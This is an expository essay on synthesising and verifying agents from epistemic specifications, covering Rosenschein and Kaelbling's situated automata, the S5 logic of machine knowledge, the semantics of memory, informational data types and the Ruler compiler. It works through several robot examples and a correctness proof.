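# Synthesising and verifying agents by what they know

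## What does it mean for a machine to know something?

An epistemic specification describes a machine by what it must know about its environment and what it must do with that knowledge. Researchers began to write such specifications in the mid-1980s, some for robots and others for networks of communicating processors, and both groups adopted a logic of knowledge that philosophers had developed with people in mind. The machines are *agents*, systems that sense their environment and act on it. Signals from the environment change an agent's internal state, and the agent's outputs change the environment. Most agents of interest are also *reactive systems*, which keep responding to their environment, as a lift controller does, instead of computing one answer and stopping, like a program that sorts a list.

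A *specification* states what a machine must do, but not how. *Synthesis* derives a machine from the specification, so the machine satisfies it by construction. *Verification* proves that an already designed machine satisfies the specification.

Knowledge matters in designing a machine because the machine has no direct access to the conditions its designer cares about. Suppose a robot must drive through a doorway only when the door is open. Its circuits can test only the robot's internal state, so the designer has to find a condition on that state that guarantees the door is open. "The robot knows that the door is open" names the weakest such condition, the one that lets the robot through as often as its internal state can justify.

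The logic of knowledge and action is somewhat older than this use of it. In *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, a revision of an MIT thesis from February 1979, Moore (1980) complained that almost all planning programs assumed complete knowledge of their situation. He gave the example of a safe, which any able-bodied person is physically able to open by dialling the right combination. A planner that checks only physical preconditions will wrongly conclude that even people who don't know the combination can open it. Work on deriving programs from temporal logic, a logic with operators for what holds next, always or eventually, started around 1981. Stanley Rosenschein's situated automata date from 1985, and he developed them with Leslie Kaelbling over the following years. They brought together two lines of work. In *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, Rosenschein and Kaelbling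 (1990) wrote that the people who synthesised circuits from temporal logic had no account of what a circuit's states meant as information, while Joseph Halpern and his associates had such an account for distributed systems but had not yet turned to automatic synthesis.

### Stored sentences and correlated states

Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, contrasted two accounts of machine knowledge. In the interpreted-symbolic-structure approach, then current in AI, a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence that expresses the fact in some formal language with a fixed meaning, or if logical rules allow that sentence to be derived from others it stores. In his own situated-automata approach, knowledge lies in the relation between the state of the machine and the state of its environment over time. The designer uses logic to describe that relation, but the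 machine need not encode any of that logic.

The stored-sentence account is attractive because its data structures have a clear meaning and its inference procedures give the machine access to far more facts than anyone could have listed in advance. But Rosenschein and Kaelbling objected that a machine that has to respond continuously often does not have time to derive formulas from a database, or to keep the database consistent with a changing world.

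The two accounts also differ on particular cases. If a robot stores the sentence "the door is open" and somebody then shuts the door, the robot still knows that the door is open on the stored-sentence account, at least as Rosenschein summarised it. On the correlational account it does not, because its state now occurs while the door is shut. (AI researchers usually called such sentences beliefs, and beliefs that may be false need separate treatment.) A second robot, which has only a wire from a switch in the door frame, stores no sentences and has no rules of inference. But if the wire is live only while the door is open, then on the correlational account this robot knows that the door is open whenever the wire is live.

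### The definition and its logic

A *local state* is the internal state of one agent or component at a given time. A *global state* combines the state of the environment with the local states of all the agents. A *run* is one complete history of global states; Rosenschein calls it a trajectory or, following the logicians, a world. A *point* is a run together with a time. The designer fixes the *system*, which is the set of runs that the laws of the environment and the construction of the machine allow.

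Let $x$ be any part of the machine that can take different values, from a single wire to the whole local state, and let $p$ be a proposition. Then $K(x,p)$, "$x$ carries the information that $p$" or "$x$ knows that $p$", has this definition:

$$(r,m) \models K(x,p) \quad\text{iff}\quad (r',m') \models p \text{ at every point } (r',m') \text{ of the system where } x \text{ has the same value as at } (r,m).$$

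Rosenschein also put it in terms of sets, which makes it easier to calculate with. A proposition is the set of points at which it holds. The meaning of a value $v$ of a location $a$, written $M_a(v)$, is the set of all points where $a$ has that value. When $a$ has the value $v$, it carries the information that $p$ exactly when $M_a(v)$ is a subset of $p$. So $M_a(v)$ is the strongest proposition that the value guarantees, and it implies all the others.

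Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) used the same definition in *What Can Machines Know?* and applied it equally to sensors, processors, robots and people. The definition satisfies the axioms of S5, the standard logic of knowledge. S5 adds four axioms to the ordinary laws of propositional logic, and each has a one-line proof from the definition.

- *Distribution*: $K(x,p) \wedge K(x,p \to q) \to K(x,q)$. If $p$ holds at every point where $x$ has its present value, and "if $p$ then $q$" does too, then $q$ holds at all those points.
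- *Truth*: $K(x,p) \to p$. The actual point is one of the points where $x$ has its present value, so $p$ holds there.
- *Positive introspection*: $K(x,p) \to K(x,K(x,p))$. Whether $K(x,p)$ holds depends on nothing but the value of $x$. If it holds at one point with that value, it holds at all of them.
- *Negative introspection*: $\neg K(x,p) \to K(x,\neg K(x,p))$. The same reasoning applies to the absence of knowledge.

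There are also two rules of inference, modus ponens and knowledge generalisation. The second lets us infer from a valid formula that $x$ knows it, because a formula that holds at every point also holds at the points $x$ cannot tell apart.

All four axioms follow from the fact that "has the same value as" is an equivalence relation, so "introspection" here does not involve a machine examining itself. The appeal for Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, was that a machine can have the formal properties of S5 without storing any formulas as data structures. Fagin and colleagues also showed that, under some assumptions about a system, no agent can reach certain combinations of knowledge and ignorance that S5 permits, which limits what a designer can ask for.

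### Six states and one bit

Suppose a robot can be in position 1, 2 or 3, and a door can be open or closed, so the world has six possible states. The machine has one bit, $b$, and a circuit sets it to 1 exactly when the door is open and the robot is in position 1 or 2.

| Robot | Value of the bit, door open | Value of the bit, door closed |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 1 | 0 |
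| Position 3 | 0 | 0 |

When the bit is 1, two states remain possible. The door is open in both, so the machine knows that the door is open. The robot is in position 1 in one state and position 2 in the other, so the machine knows that the robot is not in position 3 but does not know whether it is in position 1 or position 2.

When the bit is 0, four states remain, and the strongest thing the machine knows is that the door is closed or the robot is in position 3. It does not know where the robot is, and it does not know that the door is closed, even in the three states where the door is closed. It does know, by negative introspection, that it does not know the door to be open.

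Six states give $2^6 = 64$ propositions about the present state of the world. When the bit is 1, the machine knows the 16 propositions that contain both remaining states. When the bit is 0, it knows only four: the disjunction above, "if the robot is in position 1, the door is closed", "if the robot is in position 2, the door is closed", and the trivial proposition that is true everywhere. An engineer who had labelled this bit "door open" would interpret a 1 correctly but misinterpret a 0.

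What a machine knows can change even if its circuit stays the same, because it depends on which states and faults are possible. If a mechanical interlock keeps the door shut whenever the robot is in position 3, the door can no longer be open with the robot there. A 0 then guarantees a closed door, so the same bit carries more knowledge than before. If instead a fault can jam the bit at 1 whatever the door and robot are doing, all six states are compatible with a 1. The machine then knows nothing about the door when the bit is 1, even while the circuit is working perfectly.

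Knowledge in this sense is a property of the machine and the set of runs together, so any proof about it depends on the assumptions used to define that set. Rosenschein and Kaelbling noted that these assumptions include the agent's own behaviour. If the action circuitry never sends the robot to position 3, that too rules out states and adds knowledge. A designer who later changes the circuitry may therefore unknowingly invalidate what the sensors used to guarantee.

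Moore's other well-known example is the litmus test. For Moore, an agent learns from the test only if it knows that the test took place, what colour the paper turned, and how the colour depends on the acidity. From these it infers that the solution is acid. Somebody who walks into the room and finds a red strip on the table learns only that it is red. On the correlational account, a register that records "red" knows that the solution is acid if, in every run that puts "red" in the register, somebody dipped the paper in this solution and the solution was acid. The premises that Moore's agent had to know have become restrictions on the set of runs. The designer has to guarantee that these restrictions hold, and the machine cannot detect when they fail.

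### How much the machine remembers

The definition compares points by local state but doesn't specify what a local state contains. It may contain only the agent's current observation, or it may also include a clock or a record of everything the agent has observed. Huang and van der Meyden (2013), in *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics*, defined three choices exactly. Let $O(s)$ be the agent's observation in state $s$, and let $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_m$ be the states of the environment up to time $m$.

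- Under *observational semantics* the local state at time $m$ is $O(s_m)$, the current observation.
- Under *clock semantics* it is the pair $(m, O(s_m))$, the current observation and the time.
- Under *perfect-recall semantics* it is the whole sequence $O(s_0) \dots O(s_m)$. Because the agent makes one observation per tick, the length of the sequence also gives it the time.

The clause for $K$ stays the same in all three. What changes is which points share a local state.

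The six-state robot is enough to separate them. Let the bit $b$ be its only observation. The robot starts in position 1, moves one position along at each step, and stays in position 3 once it gets there. The door may be open or closed at the start and never changes. That leaves just two possible runs. With the door open the bit reads 1, 1, 0 and then 0 for ever, and with the door closed it reads 0 throughout. Here is what the machine knows along the run with the open door:

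| Time | Actual state | Bit | Observational | Clock | Perfect recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | position 1, open | 1 | open; position 1 or 2 | open; position 1 | open; position 1 |
| 1 | position 2, open | 1 | open; position 1 or 2 | open; position 2 | open; position 2 |
| 2 | position 3, open | 0 | closed, or position 3 | position 3 | open; position 3 |

At time 2 the three columns differ. A machine that sees only the current 0 again knows only the disjunction. A machine that also has a clock knows that the robot must be in position 3, but it no longer knows about the door, because both runs show a 0 at time 2. A machine that remembers the history 1, 1, 0 knows the full state, because only one run fits that history.

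Under clock semantics, in the run with the closed door, the machine knows at times 0 and 1 that the door is closed, since an open door would have given a reading of 1 that early. At time 2 it no longer knows this, although the door has not changed and no sensor has failed, because the evidence was in an earlier reading that the machine did not keep.

Perfect recall also has an asynchronous version, in which the agent remembers the order of its distinct observations but not how long each one lasted. In the closed-door run, such an agent remembers only a single 0. It knows that the door is closed, because the open run begins with a 1, but it never finds out where the robot is.

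Which semantics to use depends on what the designer wants to know, and the wrong choice can easily produce a proof that doesn't apply to the machine actually built. Epistemic claims under perfect recall concern an idealised agent. *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time* defines perfect recall by the condition that whenever an agent cannot distinguish two points, it has gone through the same sequence of local states on the way to both, so perfect recall in general needs an unbounded number of local states. Fagin and colleagues pointed out that even a clock that never repeats a reading needs unbounded memory. This is not a problem in small cases; the robot above could match perfect recall with one latch that keeps its first reading and a counter that stops at 2.

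The idealised agent is still worth studying. *Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation* (2010) recommends perfect recall when security or the best use of information matters, because both depend on the most an agent could learn from what it observes. Perfect recall is also the natural choice if the designer has not yet decided what the machine should store. *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (2013) assumes perfect recall and defines an agent's protocol as a function from finite sequences of observations to non-empty sets of actions, so the agent can in principle respond to anything it has observed.

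In situated automata, by contrast, $x$ is an actual location in a finite machine. If the designer wants the machine to remember something, a register has to hold it. That memory is then part of the value of $x$, so the definition of knowledge does not need to add any.

### Information and reasoning

A machine that knows something in this sense may not be able to report it. Fagin and colleagues call this notion of knowledge external. System designers ascribe the knowledge to a process when they reason about what it will do, but the process cannot answer questions on the basis of that knowledge. When its bit is 0, the one-bit machine knows that if the robot is in position 2 then the door is closed, yet none of its outputs, memory cells or wires corresponds to that sentence. To have the machine report what it knows, a designer has to build a circuit that produces the report.

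A more serious complaint is that the definition credits agents with far too much knowledge. Distribution and generalisation together imply that an agent knows every tautology and every logical consequence of what it knows, a property usually called *logical omniscience*. Philosophers objected to S5 as a theory of human knowledge partly for this reason, and partly because people are often unaware of their own ignorance, which negative introspection rules out.

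The complaint applies, for example, if the robot has a second bit, $c$, which is 1 exactly when the robot is in position 3, and both bits are now 0. Since $b = 0$, the door is closed or the robot is in position 3. Since $c = 0$, the robot is not in position 3, so the door is closed. The pair of bits is (0, 0) only in states where the door is closed, so by the definition the machine knows that it is closed, although neither bit carries that information alone and no gate in the machine has ever combined them. We would not say that a person who knew both facts but had not put them together knew that the door was closed.

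Fagin and colleagues reply that the axioms are controversial for some notions of knowledge but not for this one. The definition measures the information that a state carries, and information is closed under logical consequence whether or not anyone draws the consequence. If every point with the present value of $x$ satisfies $p$, and $p$ implies $q$, then every such point also satisfies $q$. The machine knows $q$ without inferring it, so the definition does not credit the machine with an implausible ability to reason. One can add that the stored-sentence account has a milder form of the same problem, since it also counts a machine as knowing whatever its rules could derive, whether or not the machine ever derives it.

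That reply seems right, but it limits what the word "know" can be used for. Suppose a register holds the product of two large primes. The number's factors are the same at every point where the register holds that number, so by definition the register knows them from the first clock tick. For a designer worried about an eavesdropper, a proof that the eavesdropper does not know the message is therefore very strong, because it holds even against unlimited computing power, but a proof that the eavesdropper does know it may be of very little use if extracting the message would take longer than anyone has.

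This generous definition of knowledge causes fewer problems for synthesis, because the reasoning it ignores still has to be done. To meet a requirement such as "stop when you know that the door is closed", the machine must behave differently when the two bits are (0, 0), so it needs a gate that takes both bits as inputs. In situated automata, someone works out the right gate before the machine runs, and Ruler, a compiler that Rosenschein built on the circuit language Rex, does part of this work automatically. Extracting information that the state already carries may still take a very large circuit. Rosenschein and Kaelbling observed that a circuit of depth two can compute any Boolean function, so in principle a machine can always convert the information it carries into a usable signal in constant time. But they conceded that this guarantee is academic in the worst case, when the circuit needs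 exponentially many gates.

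## How can a machine be derived whose states track the world?

Anyone can use the definition of knowledge to work out what a finished machine knows, by finding the facts that hold at every point where a register has a certain value. A designer starts instead with a list of facts that the machine will need to know, and has to find a circuit whose states track those facts as the world changes. In 1986, Rosenschein and Kaelbling analysed how information passes through a circuit and introduced a language for building circuits. Three years later, Rosenschein showed how to calculate a circuit from a description of its environment.

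### Gates, delays and Rex

The 1986 paper concerns synchronous digital machines, whose parts all update together on the ticks of one clock. It treats the parts as agents in a multi-agent system, beginning with single gates and delays. A gate computes its output from its present inputs. At each tick, a delay outputs the value it received one tick earlier. Synchronous circuits consist only of gates and delays, so a designer who can say what each does to information can in principle analyse any such circuit.

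If one input value of a gate carries the information that $p$, another carries the information that $q$, and the gate turns both into the same output value, then that output carries only the information that $p$ or $q$. For example, if wire $x$ is live exactly when a door is open, and wire $y$ exactly when the robot is lined up with the doorway, an AND gate on the two wires gives 1 only if both are true. It gives 0 for the other three combinations of inputs, so a 0 guarantees only that the door is closed or the robot is out of line. An inverter loses no information, since its two inputs give different outputs, but no gate can put out more information than it takes in. Designers still use gates because the circuit that drives the robot forward needs a single wire to test, and the AND gate combines the information from two wires on one.

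A delay outputs its input one tick later. If the input is $x$, a 1 on the output guarantees that the door was open one tick ago. What else it guarantees depends on the laws of the environment. If a fully open door needs several ticks to swing shut, the 1 also guarantees that the door is not yet shut, but if somebody can slam the door between two ticks, it guarantees nothing about where the door is now.

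For groups of components there is a rule that Rosenschein called *spatial monotonicity*. As before, $M_a(v)$ is the set of points where location $a$ has the value $v$. Then for two locations $a$ and $b$ taken together,

$$M_{[a,b]}([u,v]) = M_a(u) \cap M_b(v).$$

The pair has the value $[u,v]$ at exactly the points where $a$ has $u$ and $b$ has $v$, which proves the rule. So if $a$ carries the information that $p$ and $b$ carries the information that $q$, the pair carries the information that $p$ and $q$. If two engineers assume the same set of runs, they can therefore develop two subsystems separately and connect them, and no value in one subsystem can cancel what a value in the other guarantees. This no longer holds when the guarantees are only probabilistic, because a condition that is likely given $a$ alone can be unlikely given $a$ and $b$.

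The 1986 paper introduced Rex, a language in which a program computes the description of a machine. *Rex Programmer's Manual* (Kaelbling and Wilson, 1988) describes it as a set of functions in Lisp, the usual programming language of AI at the time. The functions define primitive machines, which the programmer combines into larger ones. The programmer can use all of Lisp, including recursion, but only at compile time. For example, a recursive function might build a circuit that compares two 16-bit numbers from circuits that compare single bits. When the function has finished, only the gates and delays remain. The running machine contains no recursion and no loops of unpredictable length, so every tick takes a bounded amount of time.

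Kaelbling (1987), then at SRI International, reported in *Rex* that programmers had already used the language for a variety of mobile-robot control programs. She wanted a language for machines embedded in an environment to support real-time programs, have a clear formal semantics, allow both numeric and symbolic programming, and run easily on parallel hardware. A circuit description meets the last requirement almost by itself, and it can also serve as the design of a custom chip. By 1990 the Rex compiler could also produce Lisp or C code, so an ordinary computer could carry out the circuit's updates.

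Rex leaves the programmer to design a circuit and then prove that its states have their intended meanings. Rosenschein and Kaelbling placed Rex closer to standard programming languages than to the declarative languages of AI, in which a programmer states facts and leaves the procedure to the system. The 1989 construction was meant to restore that declarative style without its run-time overhead.

### Informational data types

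Rosenschein's *Synthesizing Information-Tracking Automata from Environment Descriptions* sets out the construction. It begins with the problem that a value's meaning, the set $M_a(v)$, depends on the finished machine, which does not exist during design. The designer therefore has to declare what each value is intended to mean and then find a circuit that makes the declaration true.

An *informational data type* is such a declaration. It has three parts, $(D, M, R)$.

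- $D$ is the set of values that the location can hold.
- $M$, the meaning function, takes each value to the proposition that it is intended to stand for.
- $R$, the representation function, runs the other way and takes each proposition to the value that the machine should store when that proposition holds.

The two functions have to fit together. For every proposition $\varphi$,

$$\varphi \subseteq M(R(\varphi)).$$

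Storing a proposition may weaken it but must never turn a truth into a falsehood. Suppose a register holds a number $u$ from 0 to 3, which means "the robot's cell number is at most $u$". If the machine has established that the robot is in cell 1 or 2, it should store 2. This value means that the robot is in cell 0, 1 or 2, so it loses the information that the robot is not in cell 0. Storing 1 would break the condition, because the robot may be in cell 2. Storing 3 would satisfy the condition but lose more information than necessary. Rosenschein therefore generally assumed that $R$ picks a value whose meaning is as specific as the type allows.

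Every data type needs a value that represents having no information, since a machine may have none. In the register just described, that value is 3, which allows every cell. Rosenschein found it convenient to include a *valid bit* in every data type, even if the type already had such a value. The four-cell register omits this bit to keep the example small. One of his examples stores a lower bound on Fred's age as a pair, a bit and a number. The pair $[1,14]$ means that Fred is at least 14, and $[0,n]$ gives no information about his age, whatever $n$ is.

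Different parts of a machine may need the same information in different forms. If one location has the type $(D_1,M_1,R_1)$ and another the type $(D_2,M_2,R_2)$, the translation between them is

$$T(v) = R_2(M_1(v)).$$

It stores as much of the meaning of $v$ under the first type as the second type can hold. In Fred's case the designer might also state that anyone at least 18 can vote. That fact yields a circuit from the age register to a one-bit register that is 1 when the valid bit is 1 and the number is at least 18. A 0 in the new register means only that the machine has not established that Fred can vote. For example, he may be forty when the machine has so far established only that he is over 14.

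### The update function and its proof

The designer also has to describe the environment, which takes two more pieces. One is the *initial condition* $\varphi_0$, the proposition that holds when the machine starts. The other is the *strongest postcondition* function $S$, which moves a proposition forward by one tick:

$$S(\varphi) = \{(r,m+1) : (r,m) \in \varphi\}.$$

$S(\varphi)$ is the proposition that $\varphi$ was true one tick ago. The laws of the environment affect $S(\varphi)$ because every point must belong to a possible run. If the robot can move at most one cell to the right per tick, then it is in cell 0 or cell 1 at every point in $S(\text{the robot is in cell } 0)$.

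Write $r(a,m)$ for the value of location $a$ at time $m$ in run $r$. A machine with an input location $in$ and an internal location $a$ consists of an initial value $v_0$ and an update function $f$, such that $r(a,0)=v_0$ and $r(a,m+1)=f(r(in,m),\,r(a,m))$. Rosenschein's definitions of the two are

$$v_0 = R_a(\varphi_0), \qquad f(u,v) = R_a\big(S(M_{in}(u) \cap M_a(v))\big).$$

The formula for $f$ is easiest to read from the inside out. It intersects what the present input $u$ means with what the present state $v$ means, moves the result forward one tick, and stores as much of it as the type of $a$ can hold. Once the designer has fixed the two data types, the initial condition and $S$, the machine is fully determined.

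The derivation is somewhat circular, because the set of possible runs depends on the behaviour of a machine that does not exist yet. Rosenschein dealt with this by allowing approximations that err only by being too weak. The true initial condition must imply the designer's $\varphi_0$, and what the true $S$ gives must imply what the designer's $S$ gives. A designer who does not yet know which motor commands the machine will send can assume that the robot may either stay or move at each tick. If the finished robot never stands still, the machine's state will omit some facts it could have included, but nothing in it will be false.

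Rosenschein calls a location *veridical* if the meaning of its value is always true. The theorem is that if the input is veridical, then so is the state: for every run $r$ and time $m$, $(r,m) \in M_a(r(a,m))$. The proof is by induction on time.

*At time 0*, the location holds $v_0$. The point $(r,0)$ belongs to $\varphi_0$, so by the condition on $R_a$ it also belongs to $M_a(R_a(\varphi_0))$, which is $M_a(v_0)$. The meaning of $v_0$ is therefore true at $(r,0)$.

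For the step from time $m$ to time $m+1$, let $u$ be the input and $v$ the state at time $m$. Since the input is veridical, $(r,m)\in M_{in}(u)$. By the induction hypothesis, $(r,m)\in M_a(v)$. So $(r,m)$ lies in the intersection, and by the definition of $S$, $(r,m+1)$ lies in $S(M_{in}(u)\cap M_a(v))$. By the condition on $R_a$, this point also lies in $M_a\big(R_a(S(M_{in}(u)\cap M_a(v)))\big)$, which is $M_a(f(u,v))$. The location now holds $f(u,v)$, so the meaning of that value is true at time $m+1$.

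The argument assumes that the inputs are true and that the designer's $\varphi_0$ and $S$ cover everything that can really happen. A description that leaves out a real possibility puts a false expectation into the circuit. The argument does not use the assumption that $R$ is as specific as possible, so the theorem rules out false states but not useless ones. A machine that stored "no information" at every tick would satisfy it.

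Such expectations did cause problems for robots, although the best-documented case among these researchers' neighbours involved a different system, PRS, which runs stored procedures. In *Moving Walls*, Schoppers (2008) recalled a PRS program he had written for the robot Flakey. Flakey expected a doorway where there was none and mistook a wall for a movable obstacle. Schoppers concluded that the expectations built into the procedures were overriding the sensors. Rosenschein's update intersects expectation with sensing at every tick, so an expectation cannot simply replace a reading. But if the two contradict each other, the intersection is empty. An empty proposition implies everything, so any value satisfies the condition on $R$, and the construction gives no reason to think that the chosen value is true.

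### A robot in four cells

Suppose a robot stands in one of four cells in a row, numbered 0 to 3 from left to right. At each tick it stays where it is or moves one cell to the right, and in cell 3 it can only stay. A sensor reads 1 exactly when the robot is in cell 0. The robot may start anywhere, and the machine is to keep an upper bound on its position in the register $u$ described above. The meanings are these:

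- $M_{in}(1)$: the robot is in cell 0.
- $M_{in}(0)$: the robot is in cell 1, 2 or 3.
- $M_a(u)$: the robot's cell number is at most $u$.

The initial condition allows all four cells, and the smallest upper bound on all four is 3, so $v_0=3$.

If the sensor reads 1, the robot is in cell 0, whatever the old bound was. One tick later it is in cell 0 or 1, and the smallest upper bound on those is 1. Hence

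$$f(1,u) = 1.$$

If the sensor reads 0 and the old bound is $u$, the robot is in one of the cells from 1 to $u$. One tick later it is in one of the cells from 1 to $u+1$, or from 1 to 3 if $u$ was already 3. Hence

$$f(0,u) = \min(u+1,\,3).$$

The remaining case is a sensor reading of 0 with a bound of 0, which would put the robot both in cell 0 and outside it. The machine never reaches this case because it starts at 3 and both formulas always give at least 1.

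In this run, the robot starts in cell 0, waits there for one tick and then moves off with pauses. The last column lists the cells compatible with all readings before each time, which is the most information a register updated in this way could hold.

| Time | Robot's cell | Sensor | Bound $u$ | Cells that $u$ allows | Cells that earlier readings allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
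| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 to 2 | 1 or 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 to 3 | 1 to 3 |

The bound is true at every time, as the theorem guarantees, and the circuit that maintains it needs only one inverter, one OR gate and two delays. The circuit stores $u$ in binary as a high bit $h$ and a low bit $l$. At each tick, the new high bit is "not $s$" and the new low bit is "$s$ or $h$", where $s$ is the sensor reading. These two bits give the bound on the robot's position even though the circuit contains no explicit numbers or sentences about cells.

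From time 3 onwards the last two columns differ. The robot has left cell 0 and can't return, since it moves only to the right, but the data type has no value for "not in cell 0". At time 4 the register holds 3, as it did at time 0 when the robot could have been anywhere, so the fact that the robot has left cell 0 can't be recovered from the register.

The register holds 2 only when the sensor read 1 two ticks ago and 0 one tick ago. The robot was therefore in cell 0 two ticks ago and in cell 1 one tick ago, and it is now in cell 1 or 2. By the definition of knowledge, a register that holds 2 knows that the robot is not in cell 0, although the declared meaning of 2 allows that cell. The theorem guarantees the declared meaning only as a minimum, so the finished machine may know more than its designer declared. A designer who works from the declarations will not use that extra knowledge.

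In this example the loss does little harm as long as the sensor keeps working. By spatial monotonicity, a circuit connected to both the sensor and the register has the information of both. If the sensor reads 0 and the register holds $u$, the robot is in one of the cells from 1 to $u$. A machine with perfect recall could conclude no more than this, as working through the possible histories shows. The missing fact matters only to a component that is connected only to the register, or after somebody disconnects the sensor.

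The designer could also choose a type that loses no information, in which each value is the set of cells where the robot may be. Four cells have 16 subsets, but only four ever occur in the register: all the cells, cells 0 and 1, cells 1 and 2, and cells 1 to 3. Two bits can distinguish four values, so the complete information fits into the same two bits, with slightly different gates. But in general, an environment with $n$ possible states has $2^n$ subsets, and a machine that has to distinguish a large part of them needs about one bit per state. That is why designers choose coarser types, such as an upper bound, and why choosing the type is most of their job.

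### From facts to circuits: Ruler

Calculating $f$ by hand is easy with four cells. For a complicated environment Rosenschein wanted a compiler to do it, and a compiler needs formulas as input rather than sets of points. For each location the designer therefore writes a formula with a blank, such as "the robot's cell number is at most $U$". Filling the blank with a value gives the proposition that the value stands for. The designer also writes a finite list $\Gamma$ of background facts about the environment, in a temporal logic with the operators *init* ("at time 0"), *next* ("one tick later") and $\Box$ ("at every point").

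The construction asked whether one set of points lies inside another. The compiler asks instead whether it can prove one formula from another with the help of $\Gamma$. Let $a_1,\dots,a_n$ be the input locations and $b_1,\dots,b_m$ the internal ones, and let $P_x$ be the formula for location $x$. For each internal location $b$, the compiler looks for expressions $e$ of two kinds:

$$I_b = \{e : \Gamma \vdash \Box\, \textit{init}\; P_b(e)\}$$

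$$N_b = \{e : \Gamma \vdash \Box\big(P_{a_1}(a_1)\wedge\dots\wedge P_{b_m}(b_m) \to \textit{next}\; P_b(e)\big)\}$$

The set $I_b$ contains values that the location can truthfully hold at the start. The set $N_b$ contains expressions, such as $\min(u+1,3)$, that the machine can evaluate from its current inputs and state, and whose result will be true of the world one tick later.

$N_b$ may contain several expressions, which all have to go into one location. The designer supplies a function that combines them, which Rosenschein called *rconj*, for "representation of the conjunction". For example, the machine should keep the larger of two lower bounds on Fred's age and the smaller of two upper bounds on the robot's position. Applying *rconj* to $I_b$ gives the initial value of the location, and applying it to $N_b$ gives the update circuit.

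Ruler is a prototype of this compiler for a restricted language of facts. The language resembles Prolog, in which a program is a list of *Horn clauses*, rules with one conclusion and any number of conditions joined by "and". Ruler's version also allows *init* and *next*. In that style the four-cell world looks roughly like this, where the sign ":-" means "if":

```
init bound(robot, 3).
next bound(robot, min(U+1, 3)) :- bound(robot, U).
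bound(robot, if(S, 0, 3)) :- sensor(robot, S).
rconj bound(robot, min(U, V)) :- bound(robot, U), bound(robot, V).
```

The first line gives 3 as an upper bound at the start. The second allows the robot to move at most one cell a tick. The third turns a sensor reading into a bound, which is 0 if the sensor fires and the uninformative 3 if it does not. The last line is the designer's rule for combining two bounds.

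To find the update circuit, Ruler works backwards from the required conclusion, a bound on the robot's next position. Only the second line has such a conclusion, and it requires a bound on the present position, which Ruler can get from two sources. The register holds the bound $u$, which leads to $\min(u+1,3)$. The third line supplies another bound from the sensor reading $s$, which leads to an expression that simplifies to "1 if $s$ is 1, otherwise 3". The *rconj* rule then takes the smaller of the two, so the result is 1 if the sensor reads 1 and $\min(u+1,3)$ if it reads 0, as in the hand calculation.

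The first argument of each clause, here the name "robot", is a compile-time term, and Ruler matches such terms against each other as Prolog does. The second is a run-time term. Ruler accumulates run-time expressions during the proof without evaluating them, and when the proof is complete, the accumulated expression describes a circuit. Since Ruler extends Rex, the Rex compiler then simplifies the circuit, for example by computing constant parts in advance and merging repeated ones. Ruler abandons any proof that uses more than one *next* clause, because the circuit has to look only one tick ahead. If Ruler can prove nothing about a location's initial value, it sets that location's valid bit to 0.

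Because of this division, the designer has to name the things to be tracked before the machine runs. Fred gets his own register because his name is in the program at compile time. If the machine is to store the age of whoever walks in, the run-time value has to include the person's identity as well as their age, which requires a larger data type.

### Stopping the compiler early

A compiler that searches for proofs may run for a long time, and there may be infinitely many proofs to find. Rosenschein pointed out that one can stop it at any moment and still have a correct machine. Each expression in $N_b$ has its own proof, so its result will be true at the next tick whichever other expressions the compiler has found. Leaving some out can only weaken the combined statement, and the induction still holds.

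In the four-cell world, Ruler has only two expressions to find. If it stopped after finding only $\min(u+1,3)$, the register would start at 3 and stay there. If it stopped after finding only the expression that depends on the sensor, the register would hold 1 at the tick after each firing and 3 at every other time, so within one tick it would lose the information that the robot had been in cell 0. With both expressions, the bound in the register rises from 1 to 2 to 3 after the last firing. All three machines are correct, but the third carries the most information.

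More proofs generally mean more gates, since each additional expression needs a circuit to evaluate it and another *rconj* to combine it with the rest. Rosenschein suggested that the compiler could count the run-time resources the circuit used and stop when they reached a limit. A programmer with a small chip or a fast clock can then accept a less informed machine without losing the guarantee.

The same property makes some mistakes hard to notice. Suppose the designer of the four-cell machine wrote "max" instead of "min" in the *rconj* rule. The larger of two upper bounds is still an upper bound, so the rule is true and the correctness proof still holds. But the register starts at 3 and the machine can't produce anything larger, so the register stays at 3, which is always a true upper bound. To find the error, the designer has to test the machine or state separately what it ought to know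 and when.

### Cheap updates from hard inference

A reasoner that stores sentences has to draw its conclusions while the world is changing. For a derived machine, the compiler draws them beforehand, and the running circuit only evaluates the resulting expressions. Every expression the compiler can find is finite, so if each operation takes a bounded time, as adding or comparing fixed-length numbers does, the designer can use the expression's depth to bound how long an update takes. This bound doesn't depend on how difficult the proof behind the expression was, and a proof that took a week to find may produce only a single OR gate.

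Rosenschein writes that the complexity of updating the location is "entirely decoupled" from the complexity of inference in the language that describes the conditions. The inference may be intractable, and if the language is expressive enough it is undecidable, so no algorithm can decide every case that might arise during compilation.

A simple machine may be able to track a condition in a single tick even though no algorithm can find the right machine in every case. In an artificial example, the description of the environment includes the rule that a certain lamp is always lit if a given computer program eventually halts, and never lit if the program runs for ever. A machine that always knows whether the lamp is lit needs only one constant bit and no gates, so the correct circuit exists and is trivial. But choosing the value of the bit means deciding whether the program halts, and Turing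 proved that no algorithm can decide this for all programs. A compiler that gives up on the question sets the valid bit to 0, and the resulting machine is correct but does not know whether the lamp is lit.

The practical answer is to restrict the language of facts. Ruler's temporal Horn clauses were meant as a compromise between expressiveness and tractability, but they do not remove the problem. Rosenschein admitted that some Ruler programs, like some logic programs in general, lead to an unacceptable explosion of combinations. He attributed some of this to the programmer's inexperience with the tool, but he also wanted Ruler to detect proofs that are circular or repeat each other, which the prototype did not do. Moving the inference to compile time also does not guarantee a small circuit.

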